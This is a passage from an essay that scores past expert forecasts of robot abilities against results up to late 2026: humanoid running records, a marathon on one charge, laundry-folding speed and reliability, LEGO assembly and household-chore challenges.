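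Robots depend less on motion capture than they did. Parkour robots now mostly use their own cameras and scanners, and motion-tracking controllers can run without data on the robot's position in the room. But Gao and colleagues still needed motion capture to correct their simulator, and much of the data for motion-tracking controllers comes from motion capture of people.

Handling objects remains the largest gap. Amadio and Mingo Hoffman found that a policy could copy movements accurately and still let the robot's arm sag under a load. With a 4-kilogram weight on one hand, the G1's elbow moved 15.5 degrees from its proper position. Training with random forces on the hands cut this to 6.6 degrees, and the robot could then hold 6 kilograms. They also had it lift a 1.5-kilogram box from a crouch, but the policy had no information about the box and was repeating a recorded lift, so the robot would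 have made the same movement even if the box had been somewhere else.

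## 2025 to 2026: humanoid robots pass human running records

For years no robot came close to winning the 5-kilometre race described in the 2016 survey. In 2021 Cassie, the two-legged robot that learned to climb stairs, covered the distance outdoors in about 53 minutes, roughly four times as long as the fastest people take. In April 2025 most humanoid robots still could not finish a half marathon, but by the end of August 2026 humanoid robots had beaten the men's world records at four distances.

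### Sixteen months of races

In April 2025, 21 humanoids started a half marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and six finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). All six took more than two and a half hours. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that most of the robots could hardly move without remote control and that operators had to guide them for the whole race.

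More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. Robots from the phone maker Honor took the first three places. The winner, Lightning (some reports translate the name as Flash), steered itself and finished in 50 minutes 26 seconds. The human record was 57:20, which Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set in Lisbon a month earlier (Global Times, *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning'*, 2026).

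The course had slopes of up to 8%, turns of nearly 90 degrees and 100 metres of climbing in total. To encourage autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2 in the rankings, and nearly 40% of the robots ran without remote control. Staff still followed the robots in vehicles and stepped in when a battery ran low or overheated. The fastest crews could change a battery in under ten seconds.

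Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center (X-Humanoid), ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds on 22 August at the opening ceremony of the World Humanoid Robot Games, held on an indoor track in Beijing (Xinhua, *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing*, 2026). Usain Bolt's world record is 9.58 seconds. The robot ran 8.86 seconds three days later (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026) and won the final on 26 August in 8.64 seconds (The Star, *Robot Olympics ends with humanoid's 8.64-second 100m*, 2026).

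| Distance | Best robot, 2025 | Best robot, 2026 | Men's world record | Robot's average speed, 2026 | Record holder's average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s | 11.6 m/s | 10.4 m/s |
| 400 m | 1:28.03 | 38.15 s | 43.03 s | 10.5 m/s | 9.3 m/s |
| 1,500 m | 6:34.40 | 2:21.64 | 3:26.00 | 10.6 m/s | 7.3 m/s |
| Half marathon | over 2:30:00 | 50:26 | 57:20 | 7.0 m/s | 6.1 m/s |

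People's Daily Online's *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) gives the robots' track times. Robots beat the human records by about 10% in the two sprints but by 31% over 1,500 metres, because people slow down over longer distances and these robots hardly did. The 1,500-metre winner had a slightly higher average speed than the 400-metre winner, perhaps because a slow start lowers the average less in a longer race. The half marathon was much slower, but it took place four months earlier, on hilly streets and with battery changes.

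Several robots beat the human record at each distance. Tiangong Ultra won the 400-metre final ahead of three Honor Lightnings, which ran 39.45, 39.66 and 40.08 seconds, all faster than any human, according to Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026). In the 1,500 metres, the first six robots beat the human record, as Qianlong reported in *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026). Several others failed to finish, according to Liu's *从“害羞狂奔”到1500米耐力赛，机器人一天多次刷新人类纪录* (2026). Unitree, whose H1 had won both distances in 2025, took no medal at either.

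### Leg length, motors and heat

A runner's speed is step length multiplied by steps per second. Bolt took 41 steps in his record run, averaging 2.4 metres a step and 4.3 steps a second. Reuters journalists counted more than 50 steps in race video of Tiangong Ultra's 9.39-second run, according to AsiaOne's *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed* (2026), so its steps averaged less than 2 metres. The robot stood still for almost a second at the start, apparently because it missed the signal, and then took about six steps a second.

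Fast running needs joints that turn quickly. While a foot is on the ground, the body passes over it, so the leg has to sweep backwards from the hip at roughly

ω = *v*/ℓ

where ω is the turning speed in radians per second, *v* the running speed and ℓ the length of the leg. Popa (2026), in *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record*, reports that Honor lengthened its robot's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games, to 1.05 metres. Lightning's best time there was 8.94 seconds, an average of 11.2 metres per second, so its hips had to turn at about 10.7 radians per second. With the old legs they would have needed 11.8. The longer legs allow a robot to run about 10% faster at the same joint speed, although they are also harder to swing forward.

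The joints also have to produce high torque while turning this fast, and a motor's power is its torque multiplied by its speed. Guo Yijie, Tiangong Ultra's technical director, said its joints had improved in both torque and speed. He told Sun, Tao and colleagues (2026), for *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?*, that the weak points then became the circuit boards and how fast the battery could release energy. His colleague Han Gang told Qianlong's reporters that the joints' maximum torque would be enough for a small electric car.

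The heat in a motor's windings rises roughly with the square of the torque, so doubling the torque produces about four times the heat. Some half-marathon teams added liquid cooling, which lowered the temperature of the main joints from 70–80 degrees Celsius to about 60, according to China Today. Han told Liu that hot joints also respond differently, so a robot that can lean steeply into a bend without falling on its first lap may be unable to do so after three or four. Over longer distances, a team therefore has to choose a pace that the joints can sustain.

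Reinforcement learning helped find running styles that suit the hardware. X-Humanoid's engineers had planned for their smaller robot, Omni, to swing its arms as a person does. After repeated training in a simulator, Omni instead leaned forward and held its hands up near its face. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) reports Han's explanation that swinging the arms quickly overheats the shoulders and uses too much energy for the robot to last 400 metres. Omni won the 400 metres for small robots in 45.66 seconds.

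Navigation also changed. At the 2025 Games, many operators ran beside their robots, and one robot knocked a person over. Tiangong robots followed the painted lines that year, but in 2026 they located themselves on a map of the track. In every 2026 running event except the obstacle races, the operator could give only the command to start.

The engineers mostly credit better hardware for the past year's progress. Zhao Mingguo of Tsinghua University listed more powerful motors, better cooling, more flexible joints and higher peak torque. This explanation is plausible, though the engineers have an interest in praising their industry's products. Learned running already worked on Cassie in 2021, and software can't make a robot run at 11 metres per second if its motors can't turn fast enough. More companies were also trying. The number of teams in the half marathon about quadrupled in a year, and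 by 2025 more than 140 Chinese companies were making humanoids.

### A marathon on one charge

The humanoids ran fast but needed frequent battery changes. RAIBO2, a four-legged robot from the Korean research university KAIST, is built for efficiency instead. Krywko reports in *Watch a robot dog run a marathon faster than the average human* that it completed a marathon on a single charge in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds. Its average speed of 2.7 metres per second was slightly faster than the average human marathon runner's.

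Choongin Lee and his colleagues, who published the design in *Nature* in September 2026, began by measuring where walking robots waste energy. About two-thirds was lost as heat in the motors and their drive electronics, and the rest to gear friction, slipping feet and the shock of each footfall. They made the legs lighter, used the saved weight for a bigger battery, and chose motors that need less current for the same torque. They trained the policy in a simulator, rewarding it for putting the feet down softly and for not slipping or overheating. The motors recharged the battery on downhill stretches.

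RAIBO2 uses less energy per kilogram than an average human runner to cover the same distance. It travels roughly three times as far on one charge as other four-legged robots, partly because of its bigger battery. However, a person steered it by remote control throughout. Lee expects it would use more power if it ran autonomously.

### Scoring the 5-kilometre forecast

The survey asked when a two-legged robot could beat the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres of city streets. There has apparently been no such race, so Lightning's half marathon has to stand in for it. Its time works out as follows:

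- 50 minutes 26 seconds = 3,026 seconds
- 3,026 seconds ÷ 21.0975 kilometres = 143.4 seconds per kilometre, or about 2:23
- 143.4 seconds × 5 = 717 seconds, or 11:57

Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia ran 5 kilometres on the road in 12:49 in 2021, and Joshua Cheptegei of Uganda ran 5,000 metres on a track in 12:35 in 2020. Lightning's average pace was faster than the pace of either run.

The comparison holds even if the robot's pace was uneven. The first 20 kilometres of the race consist of four 5-kilometre stretches, and Lightning must have run at least one of them in 12:36.5 (a quarter of 50:26) or less. That is faster than Aregawi's record, though Lightning had a running start unless that stretch was the first.

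The race took place on 19 April 2026, 9.9 years after the midpoint of the survey. The pooled median was 11.8 years, so the lead is

11.8 − 9.9 = 1.9 years

This figure combines two versions of the question, which produced very different forecasts. The robot arrived almost exactly when respondents who gave years had predicted, but about five years before the 2031 date implied by the answers of those who gave probabilities.

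"Feasible" meant achievable within a year of trying. In April 2025 the best humanoids needed more than two and a half hours for a half marathon, and a year later one took 50 minutes. This suggests the task was already feasible in April 2025, although Honor may have started work before then or had better technology than its competitors had shown. Using April 2025 as the arrival date would add a year to every lead.

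| Forecast | Median date | Lead if the task became feasible in April 2026 | Lead if it became feasible in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, pooled | early 2028 | 1.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 2016, respondents who gave years | mid-2026 | 0.1 years | 1.1 years |
| 2016, respondents who gave probabilities | about 2031 | about 5 years | about 6 years |
| 2022, respondents who gave years | 2032 | about 6 years | about 7 years |

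The robot arrived earlier than forecast by every measure, but the 2016 respondents had no reason to be very surprised, because they had given it about a 30% to 50% chance of arriving by then.

The 2022 forecast was much further off. Respondents gave even odds that a robot would do the task within ten years, and one did it in less than four. The 2016 respondents, whose median was also ten years, had given a 10% chance of success within five. If the 2022 answers were spread similarly, respondents gave less than a 10% chance of success this soon. The 2023 survey is harder to score because its median is known only to fall before late 2033, so the robot may have beaten that forecast by up to seven and a half years.

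The 2022 answer was reasonable given the progress robots had made. Cassie ran 5 kilometres in 53 minutes in 2021, and the fastest robot in the April 2025 half marathon averaged more than 35 minutes per 5 kilometres. If times had kept falling at that rate, robots would have reached Aregawi's time in late 2034 at the earliest. The comparison is rough because the robots ran different distances under different conditions, but it suggests that extrapolating from past results would have given too late a date even in 2025, a year before the record fell.

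The forecast was about what is "feasible", so it requires only that a lab could do it, not that it happen at a public event. A strict scorer might still leave the question open until a robot races the best humans over 5 kilometres. The half marathon allowed battery changes, but a 5-kilometre race would not need them. One team changed its robot's battery only once, so at least one charge lasted 10 kilometres or more. After August there is also little doubt about the speed. At the pace of the 1,500-metre winner, 5 kilometres would take 7 minutes 52 seconds, and a robot could run more than a third slower than that and still match Aregawi.

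Robot makers have also made forecasts, but few of them are useful for judging progress in running. X-Humanoid aimed for Omni to beat the human 400-metre record of 43.03 seconds, but the robot missed it by more than two and a half seconds, including a time penalty. The company set that target only a few weeks before the race, and its larger robot beat the record comfortably on the same day. In August 2026 Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, forecast a "ChatGPT moment" for humanoids in two to three years, according to Global Times. His forecast was about robots doing tasks in unfamiliar places such as homes, not about running, and nobody can score it before 2028.

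### Is sprinting the easy part?

Many roboticists were unimpressed by the records. Popa reports that they consider running fast on a known course far easier for a machine than folding laundry. He says the Games measured "the one thing machines already do well".

There is good evidence that the robots' abilities were narrow, because their developers had adapted them to particular races. Omni was much slower a month before the Games, and its engineers then made it lighter, improved its cooling and trained it specifically for the event. An investor at the track told Liu that robots prepared for the Games usually do better there, so the results don't fully reflect what each company's technology can do. The robots also ran under their own rules, and Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt?* points out that their times don't officially replace any human record.

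Tiangong Ultra had serious trouble stopping. It crashed into a padded wall after its 9.39-second run, and after the 8.86-second run it hit the barrier again and fell, with sparks flying from its waist. Matt Bundle, who studies biomechanics at the University of Montana, told Reuters that a good top speed is no use if the robot ends up "in a heap of broken bones". Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, said she had not yet seen a robot notice an obstacle while running, decide to avoid it and slow down. In a 400-metre race, however, one robot tripped over a fallen rival, regained its balance and kept running.

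These objections do not change the score, because the survey question was only about speed and did not require the robot to stop cleanly or avoid people. The objection that the courses were prepared also applies less to the half marathon, which had hills and sharp turns, than to the track.

Sprinting may not be easy in any absolute sense, either. Dennis Hong, a roboticist at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the 8.86-second run "a significant milestone" because balance, impacts, motor performance and mechanical strength all become harder to manage as speed increases. He considered stopping safely, noticing obstacles and recovering from mistakes harder and more important. If he and the unimpressed roboticists are right that running is easier than useful work, the 2016 respondents put the tasks in the wrong order, since they expected laundry about six years before the race.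 The objection is a good reason not to treat the records as evidence of general ability, but it supports the view that forecasters misjudged running.

One event at the Games combined running with handling an object. In the 4 × 100-metre relay, each robot had to pass a baton to the next on a track 2.1 metres wide. Four runs at Tiangong Ultra's individual speed would take about 35 seconds, but the Tiangong team won in 4 minutes 11.44 seconds. No other team completed the race. A team member told People's Daily Online that the baton exchange was one of the biggest challenges.

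## 2016 to 2026: manipulation measured against its forecasts

In December 2026 robots still could not do either of the manipulation tasks in the 2016 survey. The pooled forecast date for folding laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee passed almost five years ago, and the date for assembling any LEGO set passed two years ago. Robots now fold clothes neatly in homes that are new to them, but too slowly to meet the survey's standard. No robot appears to have attempted a full LEGO set. But robots met most of the household challenges on a 2025 list over a year sooner than its author expected.

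### Hands trained in simulation

The first ambitious attempt to train a robot hand used the method that was starting to work for legs. In 2018 OpenAI used a simulator with heavy domain randomisation to train a policy that could make a real five-fingered hand turn a block to any requested orientation. In October 2019 the company used the same kind of hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. An ordinary program worked out which faces to turn, so the policy only had to turn them without dropping the cube. During training, the simulator widened its range of sizes, frictions and delays each time the policy performed well enough.

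The hand was unreliable. It solved 60% of scrambles that take 15 turns to undo, and 20% of the hardest ones, which take 26 turns. Training it to handle this single object took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. Rudin and colleagues later trained ANYmal to go up and down stairs with the equivalent of 34 days of practice. By 2021 OpenAI had closed its robotics group.

### Copying human operators

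Most groups working on manipulation turned to imitation. A person controls the robot remotely, which is called teleoperation, and a neural network learns to reproduce what the person did. The operator usually moves a second pair of arms that the robot's arms copy, or wears a virtual-reality headset. The roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (2025), describes the usual procedure as recording an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times. Training then minimises

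*L* = Σ ‖π(*o*) − *a*‖²

where *o* is what the robot's cameras and joint sensors recorded at a given moment, *a* is the operator's command at that moment, and π(*o*) is the policy's command. This needs no simulator and no reward, so nobody has to write a formula for a well-folded shirt.

The main weakness of learning from demonstrations is that errors build up. A small mistake puts the robot in a position that the operator never recorded, where the policy's next command is likely to be worse. ALOHA, a cheap two-armed system that Stanford researchers built in 2023, reduced the problem by having the policy choose about two seconds of movement at a time, so errors had fewer chances to affect the next decision. With about ten minutes of demonstrations per task, ALOHA could open a small sauce cup or slot a battery into a remote control in most attempts.

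Imitation also limits the robot to what the operator can do through the equipment. In September 2025 Holson said that operators could not feel forces at the robot's wrists, had no sense of touch, and could do little with its fingers except open and close them. He estimated from videos that robots were precise to about 1 to 3 centimetres. He pointed out that folding towels and T-shirts needs none of the missing abilities, which makes it a poor guide to how well robots would do at other chores.

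### From an image and a sentence to a movement

A policy trained on one task has to learn from scratch what an object, such as a sleeve, looks like. Vision-language-action models avoid this by starting from a model that has already learned from images and text on the internet. In October 2024 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence released π0, one of the best known of these models. The company describes it as a pre-trained vision-language model joined to a second network, the "action expert", which produces the movements.

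Suppose a robot is told to "fold the shirt". Its cameras, typically one above the table and one on each wrist, each take a picture. The vision-language model divides the pictures into small patches, converts each patch and each word into a list of numbers, and combines these lists so that its representation of the word "shirt" is linked to the patches that show the shirt. The action expert takes these numbers and the current joint angles as input and produces a chunk of 50 commands for each joint, enough for about one second of movement.

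The action expert does not compute the chunk in one go. It starts from random numbers and improves them in ten small steps, a method called flow matching. During training, the program takes a chunk *a* that an operator really performed, mixes it with random noise ε, and asks the network which way to move from the mixture to reach the real chunk:

*a*_τ = τ·*a* + (1 − τ)·ε

*L* = ‖*v*(*a*_τ, *o*) − (*a* − ε)‖²

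Here τ is a number between 0 and 1, and *v* is the network's output. When the robot is running, the program starts with pure noise and repeats the update *a* ← *a* + 0.1·*v*(*a*, *o*) ten times. For example, if the operator moved a joint to 30 degrees and the noise starts at 10 degrees, the correct value of *v* is 20 at every step, so each one adds 2 degrees and the tenth reaches 30.

This roundabout procedure is useful because there are usually several good ways to do a chore. If half the operators began with the left sleeve and half with the right, a network trained to predict the average command would send the gripper between the two. With flow matching, different random starting points lead to different complete movements, each of which reaches a sleeve. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, takes new pictures, and repeats the process.

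Physical Intelligence trains these models first on data from many robots and tasks, then on high-quality demonstrations of a difficult job such as laundry. Its next model, π0.5, tidied bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. The model had trained on data from about 104 homes, according to *Where Autonomy Works*, an assessment of robots by the research group Epoch AI (Rivière and Denain, 2026).

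In Google DeepMind's September 2025 release, a reasoning model called Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 plans a job in steps, and a vision-language-action model carries out each step (Google DeepMind, 2025). A new version, released in July 2026, can control a humanoid's whole body. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that it can also tie knots and seal a ziplock bag using a five-fingered hand with 22 joints.

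### Practice, gloves and filmed chores

Imitation alone does not train a policy to be faster or more reliable than the people who demonstrated the task. In late 2025 Physical Intelligence added practice on the robot itself. A second network estimates how many more steps a job will take from the current situation. If the estimate is 400 steps before a movement and 300 after it, and the movement took 50 steps, it saved 50 steps. The training program labels such movements "good" and worse-than-expected ones "bad", then trains the policy on both with the labels attached. At run time, the policy receives only the "good" label, which steers it toward good movements. The company reported that this more than doubled the number of jobs completed per hour on some of its hardest tasks.

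Teleoperation is slow and expensive, so several companies now collect data from people doing chores themselves. The American company Sunday has people wear gloves fitted with sensors and converts the recordings into robot data. Sunday says the conversion works 90% of the time. Dyna Robotics (2026) trained its DYNA-2 model on over a million hours of first-person video. The humanoid maker Figure is paying people a billion dollars in a year to film their chores. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump* that the success rate of Figure's robots on chores rose sixfold within about a month, which is possible only if the original rate was below 17%.

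A robot with enough general training needs very little practice on a particular job. Generalist AI reported in April 2026 that its GEN-1 model succeeded more than 99% of the time on several simple tasks after about one hour of robot data for each. The newsletter *This Week in Robotic Learning (TWIRL) #2* considers only one of the comparisons with rival models exact. GEN-1 folded a cardboard box in 12.1 seconds, while earlier models took about 34 seconds on identical boxes. It also folded 86 T-shirts in a row.

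### Laundry in December 2026

Robots have been able to fold towels since 2010, when one at Berkeley folded 50 in a row, taking about 25 minutes each. The survey's standard is hard to meet because a robot must match both the quality and the speed of a shop employee on the range of clothes a shop sells.

| Robot or model | Items | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday's Memo, July 2026 | Nine types of garment | 99.1% of 785 attempts | Median 2 min 13 s per item |
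| Gobano, November 2026 | White towels | 99.5% over 18 hours | 68% of a worker's throughput |
| Dyna's DYNA-1 | Napkins | 99.4% over 24 hours | About 60% of human speed |
| Physical Intelligence | T-shirts and shorts | 95% | Towels about five times slower than a person |
| Physical Intelligence | Harder items such as jeans | 75% | Jeans at least ten times slower |
| Gemini Robotics 2.5, November 2026 | Trousers | 40% | Not given |

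The best result on real clothes comes from the company Sunday. Its *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) describes tests in rooms new to the model, with garments from size XXS to 8XL that started in baskets, in piles or on the floor. Sunday did no extra training for any home. Two of its own annotators graded each attempt using criteria fixed in advance. The robot successfully folded shorts in all 98 attempts and blouses in 18 of 19. The results exclude socks and underwear, but this matters little for the survey's question, because shop employees mostly fold larger items.

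Of the completed folds, 73.8% received five out of five stars, but a fold could have edges up to 2 inches (5 centimetres) out of line without losing a star. That is fine for a drawer, but a clothing shop would probably want neater folds for a display table. The evidence that Memo folds "as well" as a shop employee is good but incomplete. Sunday also showed its robot and a person folding matching garments side by side with similar results, but only as examples.

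Memo misses the standard on speed. At its median time of 133 seconds, it folds about 27 items an hour. If a shop employee took a leisurely 30 seconds per item, the robot would be more than four times too slow. Even on shorts, its quickest garment, the median was 74 seconds. Speed on clothes has hardly risen since 2022, when the fastest research robots managed 30 to 40 folds an hour, up from three to six. Those robots worked at a fixed table, however, while Memo's time includes fetching the garment and adding it to the stack. Most of the progress since then has been in robots' reliability and the variety of clothes and rooms they can handle.

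That progress came mostly from general training, according to Sunday's own measurements. Its engineers gave models with different amounts of general training the same extra training in folding, then tested each in familiar and unfamiliar settings. Each success rate is based on 50 folds. The model with no general training succeeded 96% of the time in familiar settings and 14% in unfamiliar ones. In unfamiliar settings, the model given about an eighth of the general training data succeeded 90% of the time, and the model given all of it succeeded every time.

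Robots come closest to human speed when folding towels and napkins. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *Robots are finally folding towels* that the French company Gobano ran its robot for 18 hours in an industrial laundry, where it took white towels from a heap and folded them at 68% of a worker's rate. DYNA-1 folded a little over 850 napkins in 24 hours, or about one every 100 seconds. If that was 60% of human speed, as Rivière and Denain report, the person took about a minute per napkin, which seems slow. Such percentages depend heavily on which person the robot is compared with. Dyna's robots have also folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial customers in three months, so the work is good enough to sell.

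The newest results come from 20 households where Sunday placed its Memo robots in autumn 2026. Over several weeks the robots did 121 folding jobs and handled 1,860 garments, as Zhou (2026) reports in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*. Remote operators were in control for 0.2% of the working time. If the robots folded at their July pace, they worked for about 72 hours and people took over for roughly nine minutes. These figures don't measure how well or how quickly the robots folded.

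So robots meet the survey's standard for range, probably come close on quality and fall far short on speed. Speed counts here because the forecast was about matching a shop employee. Rivière and Denain argue that it matters little in a home, because the owner can do something else while the robot works, and that is a good reason to buy such a robot.

### LEGO in December 2026

Apparently no one has publicly demonstrated a robot building arbitrary LEGO sets with general-purpose hardware. In September 2025, Generalist AI showed a pair of robot arms copying small stacks of bricks that a person had just built. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have assembled larger brick models with two industrial arms, but they used a gripping tool made for LEGO and laid out the bricks in known positions.

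The closest task that Rivière and Denain assessed was assembling IKEA furniture, which also involves following a plan with many different parts. They put it in their lowest category, early research. In the best demonstration, a Berkeley robot positioned one type of plank while a person put in all the screws.

LEGO needs more precision than furniture. The studs on a brick are 8 millimetres apart, so a brick that is more than 4 millimetres out will go onto the wrong stud or none. The best robots can do much finer work than this in particular cases. One system that Rivière and Denain describe inserted four types of computer connector with 100% success, at 27 seconds per insertion. But a LEGO set requires hundreds of successful placements of pieces with many different shapes. If a robot placed each brick correctly 99% of the time and couldn't fix its mistakes, it would finish a 300-piece set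 in

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

of attempts. An even chance of finishing would take 99.77% success per brick. A robot that notices a loose brick and presses it down again could manage with a lower rate, which is why recovery from errors matters so much in assembly.

### How late they are

Each lead below runs to early December 2026, since no robot has done either task.

| Forecast | Laundry | Lead | LEGO | Lead |
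|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, pooled | early 2022 | −4.8 years | late 2024 | −2.1 years |
| 2016, respondents who gave years | late 2021 | −5.0 years | mid-2026 | −0.5 years |
| 2019, pooled | late 2025 | −1.1 years | late 2026 | −0.1 years |
| 2022, respondents who gave years | 2027 | not yet due | 2027 | not yet due |

The 2016 leads may overstate the delay by up to a year, because "feasible" meant achievable within a year of trying. If robots still can't fold laundry like a shop employee in December 2026, despite many well-funded attempts, the task was not feasible in December 2025, and the laundry forecast was at least 3.8 years too early. The task might have become feasible since then. The 2019 question was about public achievement, so it needs no such allowance.

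The same reasoning is much weaker for LEGO assembly because no company's business depends on automating it. A lab that devoted a year to it might succeed, so the 2016 forecast may have been right. The slow progress in furniture assembly suggests otherwise, but only indirectly.

Neither delay is very surprising given how uncertain the respondents were. Their pooled forecasts gave roughly a one-in-three chance that laundry would take longer than it already has, and a little over 40% for LEGO. The 2022 respondents may still be right about laundry, but robots would have to become several times faster in about a year.

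### Car parts at Mercedes-Benz

Factories are a fairer test of robots' commercial abilities because a company can arrange the work to suit the robot. Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 on 10 November 2026 and reported a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apollo 2, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and put them into the matching containers. A reasoning model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The system succeeded 96% of the time.

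Google did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, according to Ifeng's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The trial is still a good sign for transfer to new places. Apptronik's chief executive said that performance improved greatly after a few weeks of extra training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. Whether 96% is enough depends on the consequences of an error. If it is the success rate for each bracket and a car needs ten brackets, about a third of cars would have at least one wrong or missing. Rivière and Denain put the reliability of commercial warehouse robots above 99%.

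Google also tested the model on more than 200 tasks in its laboratories. Zhidongxi's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists results for some of them:

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close a toolbox lid | 0% | 93% |
| Take a hanging cup down and put it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
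| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

The average improvement across task types was smaller, a relative increase of 30% to 100%, and the model worked 20% to 30% faster than its predecessor. It scored 40% on trousers, far below the 98.8% that Sunday reported. The tests differed, but the gap suggests that a model covering hundreds of tasks is still well behind one whose developers focused on a single chore.

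Google used its general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, to speed up the training. Argon generated thousands of simulated practice sessions from images of real scenes, and the engineers combined these with real demonstrations. Google also used Argon to identify possible causes of failures in recorded attempts and to test fixes in simulation and on real robots. Simulation had been of limited use for robot hands since the Rubik's Cube work, but it is becoming part of manipulation training again.

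Robots already do simpler handling commercially. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm that picks and stows warehouse items from books to bags of sweets, is close to human speed on each operation and calls a person when it gets stuck. Boston Dynamics' Stretch appears to unload heavy boxes from containers faster than people do. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors on flexible cables into battery packs with 99% reliability at human speed. The 2016 survey didn't cover any of these jobs. If it had included warehouse picking, manipulation would have had at least one success to weigh against laundry and LEGO.

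Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the hardest part of such work is noticing that something has gone wrong and deciding what to do next. Roberts wrote that the revealing moments in the August 2026 robot games came from small problems, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifted unexpectedly.

### Household challenges met early

At least one dated forecast about manipulation was too pessimistic. Holson published his list of 15 tasks in September 2025 because he was disappointed that the first World Humanoid Robot Games featured kickboxing instead of chores. The list had a bronze, a silver and a gold challenge in each of five categories. Entrants had to show a general-purpose robot working autonomously in an uncut video at normal speed. The robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson took to do the same task.

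Holson meant the list partly as a prediction. He told Scientific American, in *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, that he expected robots to do some bronze tasks within two months, silver and gold tasks over the following six months, and the hardest after a year or a year and a half. The first success came by mid-October 2025, when a robot from IHMC Robotics went through a door with a round knob in 18 seconds. Holson had expected that by December.

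Most of the other tasks were completed on 22 December. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reported gold-medal performances in three categories and silver in the other two. The company's robots went through a self-closing door that opens towards them, unlocked a door with a key, washed a greasy pan, made a peanut butter sandwich, turned a sock inside out and used a dog-waste bag. *Scientific American* credits the company with 11 of the 15 tasks. The company itself counts ten. It left out peeling an orange because its robot used a tool, which Holson's rules forbade for that task.

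Physical Intelligence started with a model it had already trained on a wide range of robot data, and most of the tasks then took less than nine hours of new data each. To find out how much the earlier training mattered, the company trained an ordinary vision-language model that had never controlled a robot on the same task data. That model completed none of the tasks and on average got 9% of the way through, compared with 72% for the full system.

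In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, his follow-up post, Holson wrote that robots had met nearly all the challenges in three months, about 15 months ahead of his 18-month forecast. His mistake was to assume that using a key and spreading peanut butter would need force sensors, which Physical Intelligence's robots don't have. The policy can instead learn to judge forces from wrist-camera images of the rubber fingertips and the object bending.

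However, the standard for these successes was much lower than for the survey's tasks. A robot needed to succeed only once, at a tenth of a person's speed, and by that standard a laundry robot would have arrived many years ago. Physical Intelligence's policies succeeded in 52% of attempts on average. For some tasks the company used arms fixed in place instead of a mobile robot, and its robot picked the key up from a table, although Holson had asked for one dropped into its hand. Holson said the robots might fail with a different table, lighting or sock.

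When Holson wrote his follow-up, four of the original tasks remained: going through a self-closing door that opens away from the robot, peeling an orange without a tool, using a key dropped into one hand without help from the other hand, and hanging up a man's dress shirt. The shirt starts with one sleeve inside out, and the robot has to fasten at least one button. Holson had thought the shirt task was 3 to 10 years away. Physical Intelligence didn't attempt it because its gripper was too wide to fit inside the sleeve. Gemini Robotics 2.5 scored 62% on hanging a cardigan, which is a step towards it.

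Holson used to think useful home robots were at least 15 years away, but because of these results he now says at least six. He didn't go lower because a working demonstration is usually a long way from a product. Waymo's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but he couldn't buy a ride in one until 2024.

### Brooks on dexterous hands

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, has been more cautious, and for longer. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated technology predictions, which he has reviewed every year since. He predicted that dexterous robot hands would be generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped they would be by 2040.

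The first date is a lower limit, not a median, so it has no lead to calculate. It would be wrong only if such hands arrived before 2030, and as of December 2026 they have not. The five-fingered hand that Google's models control can tie a knot, but those models are available only to the company's robotics partners, and most working systems still use simple two-fingered grippers. Whether the prediction holds until 2030 may depend on what "dexterous" means. Companies have sold robot hands with many joints for years, but it has been hard to get them to do varied work reliably.

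In a September 2025 essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argued that robots would not become dexterous by learning from videos of people, because videos leave out touch. Three months later, Physical Intelligence had robots without touch sensors using keys, which counts against the strongest version of his argument. But those robots had learned from teleoperated robots and needed hours of data for each task. The companies now training on huge collections of filmed chores are testing his claim much more directly.

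## Does the forecasting record show a split inside robotics?

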